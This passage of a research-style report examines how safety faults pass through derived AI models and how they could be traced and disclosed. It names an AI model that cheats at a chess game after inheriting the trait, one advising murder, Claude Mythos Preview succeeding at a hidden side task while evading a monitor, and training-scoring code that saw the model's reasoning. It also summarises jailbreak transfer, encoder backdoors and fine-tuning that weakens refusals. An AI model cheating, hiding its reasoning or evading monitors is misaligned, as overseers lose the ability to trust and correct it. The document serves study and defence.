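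In distillation, the student never receives the teacher's weights, so nobody could use modelDNA or the test in *AWM* to check the American agencies' accusations against Moonshot or StepFun. Comparing models' answers may give a hint. *TokenPrint* (2026) tested five students of DeepSeek's R1 and found that each one's true base was among the two closest models, but was the closest for only one student. The closest model to one student was another R1 student that had started from a different Qwen base. The shared teacher seems to have left a trace in both, mixed with what they had inherited from the Qwen family.

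### How far testing can replace disclosure

In the repair assistant example, if D released its weights, an outsider could almost certainly identify B's image encoder, because D had not changed it and the weights would match exactly. A good weight test would very probably trace the language model to A-Chat, but it might not show which release D had used, since modelDNA reports a tie when two candidate parents are closely related. Testing could therefore bring outsiders to step 3 or 4 on the scale for these two components. They would learn almost nothing about C's chatbot, the 6,000 answers D discarded or the safety tests D reran. If D kept its weights private, even the link to A would be a matter of probability.

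A match also does not show who copied whom, because the scores are the same in both directions and two similar models may both derive from a third that nobody has compared. Release dates usually help, but a company's internal records are better evidence.

Tests are most useful for checking a parent that the developer has named. That takes one comparison, so a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would be acceptable. At the same rate, searching all 3.27 million models on Hugging Face for an unnamed parent would produce more than 3,000 false matches, which an investigator would have to rule out one by one.

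## Experiments on which safety properties a derived model inherits

Once a developer's statement or a lineage test has established which base model, encoder and teacher went into D's repair assistant, a customer still has to work out what that means for safety. Company A may have published good safety results for A-Chat, and outside researchers may have published a weakness in it. Experiments so far suggest that the customer can't rely on the good results applying to D's assistant, and should assume the assistant has the weakness until a test shows otherwise.

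### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 requests that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

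Mixing safety examples into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 such examples and 22.1% with 1,000, both about four times the original rate. Refusals on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others, so a test that neglected these four subjects could miss much of the change.

Newer models have the same problem. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The assistant refused 57.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, down from 87.0% before fine-tuning, while its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. A developer who checked only medical performance would have missed the drop in refusals, and Harvey's check on Tenet had the same gap. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model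 families and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.21% to 39.91%.

The average change in safety is a poor guide to any one model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, ran 15 public benchmarks on models that others had already released. The models in their Llama-3.2-1B group scored on average 4.9 points out of 100 lower on safety than Meta's Instruct version. But the group includes the pre-trained model from which Meta made the Instruct version, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. The four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.7 points on average.

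Individual Qwen models ranged from a programming assistant that lost 13.5 points on safety to a version for calling software tools that gained 18.5. The second model seems to have been safer partly because it refused more requests of all kinds, since its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7 points. Han and Takahashi conclude that the task and safety notes on a model card cannot replace tests. They also compared the internal patterns the models use for refusing, and found that a derived model could match its base closely and still lose a lot of safety. A near-perfect match on a lineage test is therefore weak evidence that the safety training survived.

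Several teams have compared medical models with the general models they came from. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety and its derivative II-Medical-8B scored 4.50. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 and its medical derivative 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) gave models pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. A medical version of Qwen3-8B made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 for its base, but chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than their bases, while a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently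 safer.

A parent's results are a useful starting estimate, since many derived models stay within a few points of their parents. But the exceptions are large, they go in both directions, and nothing on the model card reliably identifies them. D would also need to test its model again if it repeated the training, even on the same 44,000 answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints and found that harmfulness scores changed, often substantially, with the number of passes over the data and even with the random seed.

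Developers can sometimes repair the damage, but one method requires knowing the base model. Han and Takahashi calculated a small correction from Meta's Instruct model and added it to the weights of each Llama derivative without further training. The derivatives' average safety rose by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the correction withstands determined attackers, and it had worse side effects on Qwen models. A customer who has the assistant's weights could try this, but only after learning that A-Chat is the base.

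### Weaknesses that stay with the base

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether vulnerability to particular jailbreaks comes from a model's data or from the specific base model. For each of 25 training-data recipes, they took three base models that differed only in the random seed of their pre-training. They then gave every base model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order in each run, producing 150 models with a billion weights apiece.

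Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Two models from the same base failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. Two models from different bases had a correlation of only 0.811, even when the bases had trained on identical data. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779. When the team pre-trained one base again with its original seed, the correlation was still only 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in graphics card calculations added up over the run.

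Someone assessing D's assistant has good reason to want step 4 on the disclosure scale, because a jailbreak that works on one A-Chat model may fail on another. In the experiment, the most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs of models from the same base, but in only 27% of pairs from different bases with the same data.

The exact base is less useful for predicting how often a model fails. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the individual base for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The 0.984 figure is also probably close to the maximum, because both models in each pair had the same safety training and no further changes. D fine-tuned A-Chat on thousands of repair answers, which could change its weaknesses much more.

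Weaknesses persist at least partly through more ordinary fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that attacks prepared on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than attacks prepared on unrelated models. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports a similar pattern for image classifiers, based on more than 20,000 comparisons. A thesis on the same work, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), describes 352 models from 21 families of public base models. Merging doesn't reliably remove shared weaknesses either. According to *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), merged models from one base can be vulnerable to the same attack even when every component model was safe by itself.

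These results strengthen the security argument for keeping an open base model's name secret. In the image study, an attacker who had the base model's weights did about as well as one who also knew how the developer had trained the finished model. But secrecy may not last long, because an attacker needs to identify the base only once. Chang and colleagues could match each of 75 models to its sibling from the same base by looking only at which jailbreaks worked, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. They didn't try this on models with different fine-tuning, so D's assistant might be harder to identify.

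### Backdoors in a reused encoder

The question for B-Vision 2 is whether it represents pictures correctly, since an image encoder doesn't refuse requests. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, planted backdoors in two types of image encoder and tested the systems built on them. When a picture contained the trigger, which people couldn't see, over 99% of the time the systems described something the attacker had chosen. The attacker didn't need to know anything about those systems or their purpose.

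Developers often freeze an encoder to avoid damaging it, as D did with B-Vision 2 and as the developers of LLaVA, a widely used image-and-language model, did with OpenAI's CLIP. Freezing an encoder also preserves all its faults. Ordinary tests of the repair assistant wouldn't reveal a backdoor like this, because photographs without the trigger get normal descriptions. Liu and Zhang also report that the best detection methods of the time missed their backdoor. Their experiment shows that such a backdoor can survive reuse, but they don't estimate how many public encoders contain one.

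Further training may weaken an inherited flaw, so customers need to know whether the developer retrained a reused encoder. Naver, for example, froze the audio encoder it reused but retrained the vision encoder. If someone found faults in the original versions of both, Naver's customers could be confident that the audio encoder still had its fault, but they would have to test the vision encoder.

*Assimilation Matters* (2025) tries to detect backdoors in the text encoders of CLIP, SigLIP and a CLIP variant for longer texts. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) addresses detection for vision encoders. If methods like these become reliable, one check of B-Vision 2 would cover every product that contains an identical copy. A published hash would identify those products, but it wouldn't show that B's original file was safe.

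Attaching an encoder can also weaken a language model's refusals, even when the encoder itself has no fault. Qi and colleagues connected a CLIP encoder to Llama-2-7b-Chat and trained the combination on questions about images. On their text-only test of prohibited requests, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 0% to 18.8%. A reader could not have predicted this increase from safety results published by the encoder's developer or the language model's developer, even if both sets were accurate.

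### Traits that pass through unrelated data

D searched C-Pro's answers for unsafe advice before training on them. This search would catch harmful statements, but a student model can also acquire traits that the text never mentions. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in April 2026.

Their best-known experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the team told the teacher to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained the student on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. The headline quotes advice that another student model gave to a user who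 was fed up with their husband. This quotation suggests that harmful traits can be passed on in the same way, but it doesn't show how common such answers were.

The filter leaves almost no room for an ordinary message. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure with smaller open-weight models:

1. The teacher receives a standing instruction such as "You love cats" and a request to continue a list of numbers, for example 378, 232, 489, 550.
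2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on these answers without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. The student answers 50 differently worded questions 100 times each, and the researchers count how often it mentions the animal.

Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears, although a person reading the data would notice nothing about cats or owls. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in small Pythia models, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier work on larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order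 seems to matter more in some models than in others.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. To illustrate the idea, suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1. It outputs *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *a*. Raising *a* to 1.2 creates a teacher that outputs 2.2 instead of 2.

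A student with the original weights is now trained to output 2.2. Both weights contribute equally to the number, so training raises each to 1.1. The student's preference for owls therefore grows from 1 to 1.1, although it was trained only on a number. Another student starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so it outputs 3. Training it to output 2.2 lowers both weights by 0.4, which reduces its preference for owls.

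The same reasoning works for a real model if the changes are small. Let Δ be the change that turned the shared starting weights into the teacher's, and let *J* be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of this movement and Δ is the same multiple of |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at right angles to it, whatever the training data is about.

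The theorem guarantees the direction of the change, but the effect may be too small to notice. It applies only to a small step from shared starting weights, and it does not rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

### Teachers and students with different bases

Early experiments suggested that a shared base was necessary in practice too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the owl preference studied by Cloud and colleagues did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. With an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers, for example, the Qwen student chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that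 transfer requires a shared starting point because the student must have the same internal links between traits and number patterns as its teacher.

Tang and colleagues found exceptions by running the experiment thousands of times with different settings. They compared each student with control students trained on a neutral model's numbers, and counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

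| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |

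The medians leave out the students that didn't beat every control, so the typical gain between different models was smaller than 0.8 points. But 5,010 students in the last row beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. Transfer therefore does occur between models with different starting weights, but it is usually tiny, and a test with a few runs could easily miss it. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

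Tang and colleagues had planned to make this comparison with published Pythia models whose documentation said they had different starting weights. They discovered that the models shared the same starting weights and had to train replacements. An assessor who relied on the documentation would have wrongly concluded that a teacher and student drawn from these models had different starting weights.

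A shared base seems to matter much less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In that setting, a preference passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tested, which included pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. This applies to labs that distil their own models, but not to D, which had only C-Pro's text. Preferences may also pass more readily through ordinary text than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

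Testing a teacher doesn't fully show what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups showed about the same preference when tested, but the teachers trained on documents that stated it at the beginning passed on much less of it. So even if C had published all its safety results for C-Pro, they would be useful to D's customers but incomplete.

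### Replications and disputed limits

Nief and colleagues reproduced subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and they consider it fragile. The effect depended on the width of the adapter that the student trained. Qwen students mentioned wolves most often, 50.4% of the time, with an adapter of width 32. At width 512 the rate was 10.3%, close to the 8.9% before training, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the standing instruction. The student that reached 50.4% had trained and answered with Qwen's default instruction, and without any instruction it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time.

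If the effect needs an adapter, it poses little risk to D's customers, because D trained all of A-Chat's weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a Pythia model. That model is far smaller than a commercial assistant, and their training method differed from the usual one, so it is still unclear whether the effect occurs in products like D's.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a student model can inherit more than simple preferences from its teacher. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. In another, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% without that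 training. In both experiments, the student shared a base model with its teacher and learned from the teacher's probabilities.

In a third experiment, text alone passed on a skill. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and training a student on those answers raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. This skill is harmless, but the result matters for developers that train new models on text from their earlier ones. DeepSeek trained R1 on text from R1-Zero, and outsiders can see that both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. They can't check whether Claude Opus 5 and its teachers started from the same model, because Anthropic didn't name the teachers.

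### Which facts would change a risk assessment

For the repair assistant, four disclosures would make a practical difference to a customer.

| Disclosure | What the customer could do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of A-Chat | Try its known weaknesses on the assistant and use it for before-and-after tests | Consistent across studies, but the most detailed one used small models |
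| B-Vision 2's hash, and whether D froze it | Apply other people's checks of the same file | Certain for an identical copy; weak once D has trained it further |
| C-Pro's name, and whether it shares A-Chat's starting weights | Judge the risk of traits that a text filter can't catch | Strong for a shared start; disputed otherwise |
| Safety tests that D reran, with results | Use them in place of A's results | Direct, but only for the version and settings tested |

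The rerun tests are the most valuable of these because they measure the finished product. The other facts mainly help a customer decide which further tests to run and how to interpret them. The teacher's identity matters least when the teacher has different starting weights from the student and supplied only text. It matters much more if C built C-Pro on A-Chat, which a customer couldn't learn from either company's name.

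D's tests also have to be large enough to detect a fall in refusals. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), detecting a fall from 87% to 57.5%, as in *SafeTune*, would take about 30 harmful requests per model. Detecting a fall from 87% to 82% would take about 800. If both models do equally well on a short test, the result can therefore rule out a large fall but not a moderate one.

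The evidence is thinnest for products that combine all three routes. Qi and colleagues came closest, by adding an encoder and fine-tuning at the same time, but they didn't measure the two effects separately. No experiment described here combined both changes with a teacher that had a hidden trait. Much of the detailed work on subliminal learning concerns preferences for particular animals, and the controlled study of jailbreaks used models with at most a billion weights because pre-training several larger ones on the same data would have cost too much. Large developers already train successive versions of such larger models, so they could run many of these comparisons on their own checkpoints, which outsiders can't obtain.

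## Tracing a fault through related models

In the experiments on inheritance, researchers had mostly built the models themselves and knew how they were related. Someone who finds a fault in a released model has to work out where it came from and which other models might have it. Anthropic and OpenAI each published such a case in April 2026. Both companies could look at their own training records, but the fault still reached several models in each case.

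### Exposed reasoning in Claude models

Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the program that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning can see the reasoning, the model may learn to make it look good instead of using it to show what the model is doing.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error let the scoring code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it later turned up in 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

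Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models. It thinks the error may have made Mythos Preview better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. In a test where a model has to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, while earlier models almost never did. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so the error may explain little of the increase.

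The error went unnoticed for a long time, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a review by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Redwood speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have caught the error. At a rate of 8%, about eight of the 100 would have contained reasoning, and the chance of drawing none is roughly one in 4,000.

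In December 2025 Anthropic added a note to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had still not trained on the model's reasoning. For Opus 4.6 it disclosed a separate exposure, which Redwood puts at less than 0.01% of samples. A customer who read both documents would have assumed that the problem was negligible.

The same error in their training setup connects these Claude models, whether or not they share any weights. A record of base models, encoders and teachers would therefore not have shown which models to check. Only Anthropic could have identified them, by looking up which models it had trained with the faulty code.

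A record of teacher models would help trace the fault into later models. Early in training, Anthropic fine-tunes its models on transcripts from previous ones. Redwood warns that later models could partly inherit a habit of hiding their reasoning this way, even if their own scoring code worked properly. Outsiders can't trace this for Opus 5, because Anthropic's public summary doesn't name the earlier models. The exposure also recurred. Webull, a trading platform that summarised a later Anthropic report, says it affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which may or may not reflect the same error.

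### Goblins in GPT models

The fault in OpenAI's models was harmless and much easier to notice. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models' metaphors increasingly featured goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but use of the word rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy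 responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't, for the same tasks. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This explained the mentions in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses. OpenAI also tracked mentions over the course of training and found that they had grown by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model had been told to be nerdy.

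OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured outputs that mentioned creatures, the model produced more of them, and developers reused some of its outputs as fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many references to goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

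The evidence that GPT-5.5's habit came from reused data is circumstantial. OpenAI found the words in the data but doesn't report retraining the model without them. The habit could also have come from the reward, since GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had identified the cause, or from any weights the model shares with earlier releases.

Users could see the goblins, and one of them found OpenAI's remedy, a line in GPT-5.5's instructions in Codex, before the company explained it. The 2026 article *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reproduces a post of 28 April, a day before OpenAI's account, in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor, quoted the line about goblins. But nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the reward or the fine-tuning data. A simple search of that data could find the words, but it could not find the kind of preferences that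 pass through number sequences in subliminal learning.

Related models can show similar symptoms for different reasons. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes cited instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment. Anthropic believes this happened because it had trained the Claude 4 models on transcripts released with the experiment. An early version of Opus 4.6 also brought up Jones Foods, but it never followed the instructions, and its internal activity suggested it knew about the paper on the experiment, which the transcripts don't mention. An outsider who saw only the two models' answers might have wrongly concluded that one had inherited the fault from the other.

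### How an outside finder would proceed

Suppose a customer finds a prompt that makes D's repair assistant explain how to disable a gas safety valve. The fault could come from A's language model, C's answers or D's training. If D has named A-Chat 7B and its release date, the customer can download that model and try the prompt on it. If A-Chat gives the same advice, the fault probably started with A or earlier, and other models built on A-Chat may have it too. If A-Chat refuses, the fault more likely came from C's answers or D's training. A customer who knows only that the assistant is "built on open-source technology" can't run this comparison and can only ask D.

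Software researchers have an established procedure for such discoveries, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee adapted this for AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) and proposed a public list of model flaws like the one for software vulnerabilities. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope. D's assistant has a narrower purpose than A-Chat, so the same answer could be a flaw in only one of them.

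In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed that a single report should reach every developer whose model may share a flaw. At present the person who finds the flaw has to do most of the work of alerting those developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Most of the forms collect only the model's name, although developers said they also need to know the version and how the person reached the model, for example through a website or inside another company's product.

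FLARE-AI is an open-source system meant to replace these separate reports with one. A finder first says whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the system redirects to the proper authorities. The finder then fills in as few as six required fields and tags the affected model. The software turns this into a machine-readable report, suggests recipients based on the tag, and sends it to the developers, security agencies and incident databases the finder selects.

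A report tagged "A-Chat 7B" goes to A, but it goes to D only if the system has a record that D's assistant came from A-Chat. FLARE-AI doesn't yet handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a different way of routing reports, in which developers subscribe to tags at a coordination centre. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to "Llama 3.3". D could subscribe to "A-Chat 7B" and, if the centre kept its subscribers confidential, get the warnings without revealing its base model to competitors. This is a sensible compromise for a company with real trade secrets. But it works only if D knows its own model's ancestry, and D's customers still couldn't tell whether a published warning concerned them.

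### A faulty base with 100 derivatives

Suppose A-Chat has a fault and 100 models derive from it, each made by a different developer. Thirty of the developers name the model they started from. If all 100 developers worked directly from A-Chat, a notice sent to those who named it would reach 30 and miss the other 70.

The number falls if some of the models descend from A-Chat indirectly. Suppose 60 developers started from A-Chat, 40 others started from models those 60 released, and 30% of each group name their parent model. Eighteen of the direct derivatives are easy to find. Twelve of the other 40 developers name a parent, but only about four of those parents can be traced to A-Chat through their own documentation. The notice therefore reaches about 22 developers, and about eight others miss it even though they named their parent models.

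Lineage tests could identify some of the developers who did not disclose their reuse. If 50 of the 70 in the simpler case had released their weights, a test that identified 90% of those models would find 45 more developers.

| How the sender finds the derivatives | Developers reached | Developers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Named parents, all models made directly from A-Chat | 30 | 70 |
| Named parents, 40 models made from another derivative | about 22 | about 78 |
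| Named parents plus weight tests, all models made directly from A-Chat | 75 | 25 |

The last row is optimistic, because a search of Hugging Face would produce many false matches. The row also leaves out 20 developers who keep their weights private, and their products may have the most users.

A developer that receives a notice may have a model without the fault. If further training had removed the fault from half the derivatives, the 30 notices in the first row would reach the developers of about 15 faulty models and miss those of about 35. Each recipient would have to test its own model to find out whether it had the fault.

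Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied a similar case in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, following 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged. They found that 136 of these had served as the base for 419 fine-tuned models, and that one, the image-recognition model YOLO11, had 100 direct derivatives. They identified derivatives through Hugging Face's base-model field, so they could count only those whose developers had filled it in. If those were 30% of the total, as in the example, YOLO11 would have about 333 direct derivatives.

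The scanner had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives, about 10%. This figure doesn't show how many inherited the fault, because unscanned models have no warning either. One flagged text classifier had 24 derivatives, most of them unscanned, and only four had moved to a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that warnings stay with the original model while the risk spreads to others.

### Component lists and patches

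Software suppliers can send more precise notices because many keep a list of the components in each product, called a software bill of materials. A notice might list versions 2.0 to 2.4 of a library as vulnerable and version 2.5 as fixed. A company searches its lists for those versions, installs 2.5 and tells its customers. If a product contains the library but never uses the vulnerable part, the supplier can state that the product isn't affected. Even this system has gaps, and *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026), on attacks through software suppliers, cites research that found no accurate analysis of how vulnerabilities spread across a whole software ecosystem.

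An AI bill of materials could help with the search, but a match would be weaker evidence of a fault than it is for software. A software library is usually the same file in every product that contains it, so each product has the library's vulnerabilities too. D has changed every weight in A-Chat, so the fault may have survived, weakened or disappeared. A fault that came from C's answers would be even harder to look up, because D's product contains no part of C's model.

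The comparison also fails when a fault has to be repaired. Many of the faults that Nguyen and colleagues studied lie in the file format, which can run hidden code when someone loads the model. A developer can fix that by removing the code and saving the same weights in a safer format. When the fault is in the weights, the developer has no separate piece to replace. A could retrain A-Chat and release a corrected version, but that wouldn't change D's assistant. D would have to start again from the new version, repeat its fine-tuning, retrain the network that connects the image encoder, and rerun its safety tests. The closest thing to a patch is a correction that developers add directly to a derivative's weights, as Han and Takahashi did with Llama models.

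OpenAI couldn't easily patch its own model either. It removed the goblin reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. So it added an instruction to Codex to suppress goblins, and published a command for switching the instruction off. This kind of workaround is good enough for a verbal habit, but it would be weak protection against a dangerous fault in an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model can leave the instruction out.

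Without a patch, prompts that trigger the fault are the most useful thing a notice can contain, because each developer can use them to test its own model. Sending those prompts privately to the 30 developers who named A-Chat would do little harm. But only a public warning can reach the other 70, and if it includes the prompts, attackers can try them on all 100 models before any have been retrained.

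## Who is liable under the EU's new Product Liability Directive

If D doesn't get a warning about a faulty base model in time and its repair assistant injures someone, that person will want compensation. The EU's rules on this change on 9 December 2026, when member states must start applying the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own statutes. This one replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its central rule that a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was.

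A company that sells a finished product usually cannot avoid liability by describing its model so vaguely that nobody can find where a fault began. Vague documentation protects the supplier of the faulty part more than it protects the seller, and it can leave the injured person with nobody to sue if the seller goes bankrupt.

### Software, components and information

The new directive expressly covers software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the old directive covered software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Under the new one, a component is any item, "tangible or intangible", that goes into a product or connects to it. A's weights and B's encoder therefore almost certainly qualify as components, even if A argued that a file of numbers is only information.

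That argument matters because the directive does not count information as a product, and so excludes the content of e-books and media files. The argument would be stronger for C, which supplied only text, so the maker of a teacher model is probably not liable under the directive.

D might also argue that bad repair advice is information rather than a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that harmful health advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. D's argument is weaker than the newspaper's, because D's software generates the advice and the new directive's preamble lists AI systems as software. Courts have not yet settled the point.

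Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A law firm that lost a client because of an error by Harvey's Tenet would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

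### Manufacturers, modifiers and open-source suppliers

D is the manufacturer of the assistant because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. D is liable for any defective component it built into the assistant. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the assistant defective, and the injured person can demand full compensation from either.

A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back on the market. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or alters or increases an existing one. Turning a general chatbot into an adviser on gas appliances may well qualify, unless the chatbot's original developer had planned for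 such uses. The AI Act has a separate test for modified models.

This hardly affects D, which is liable anyway. It matters more to a company that only fine-tunes a model and releases the result. Such a company can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part it didn't affect. A frozen encoder fits this description well, unlike a language model whose weights have all changed. A developer who added an adapter would have to separate the adapter's effect from that of the unchanged base model. In each case the company needs a record of exactly what it started from and what it changed.

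The original maker's liability is less clear. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise later if it authorised the modification that caused them. On a literal reading, a licence that lets anyone fine-tune A-Chat authorises such modifications. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of other components merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A licence goes further by giving permission, so courts could decide either way.

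The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a university lab published an encoder on these terms and D built it into the assistant, D, not the lab, would be liable for the encoder's faults.

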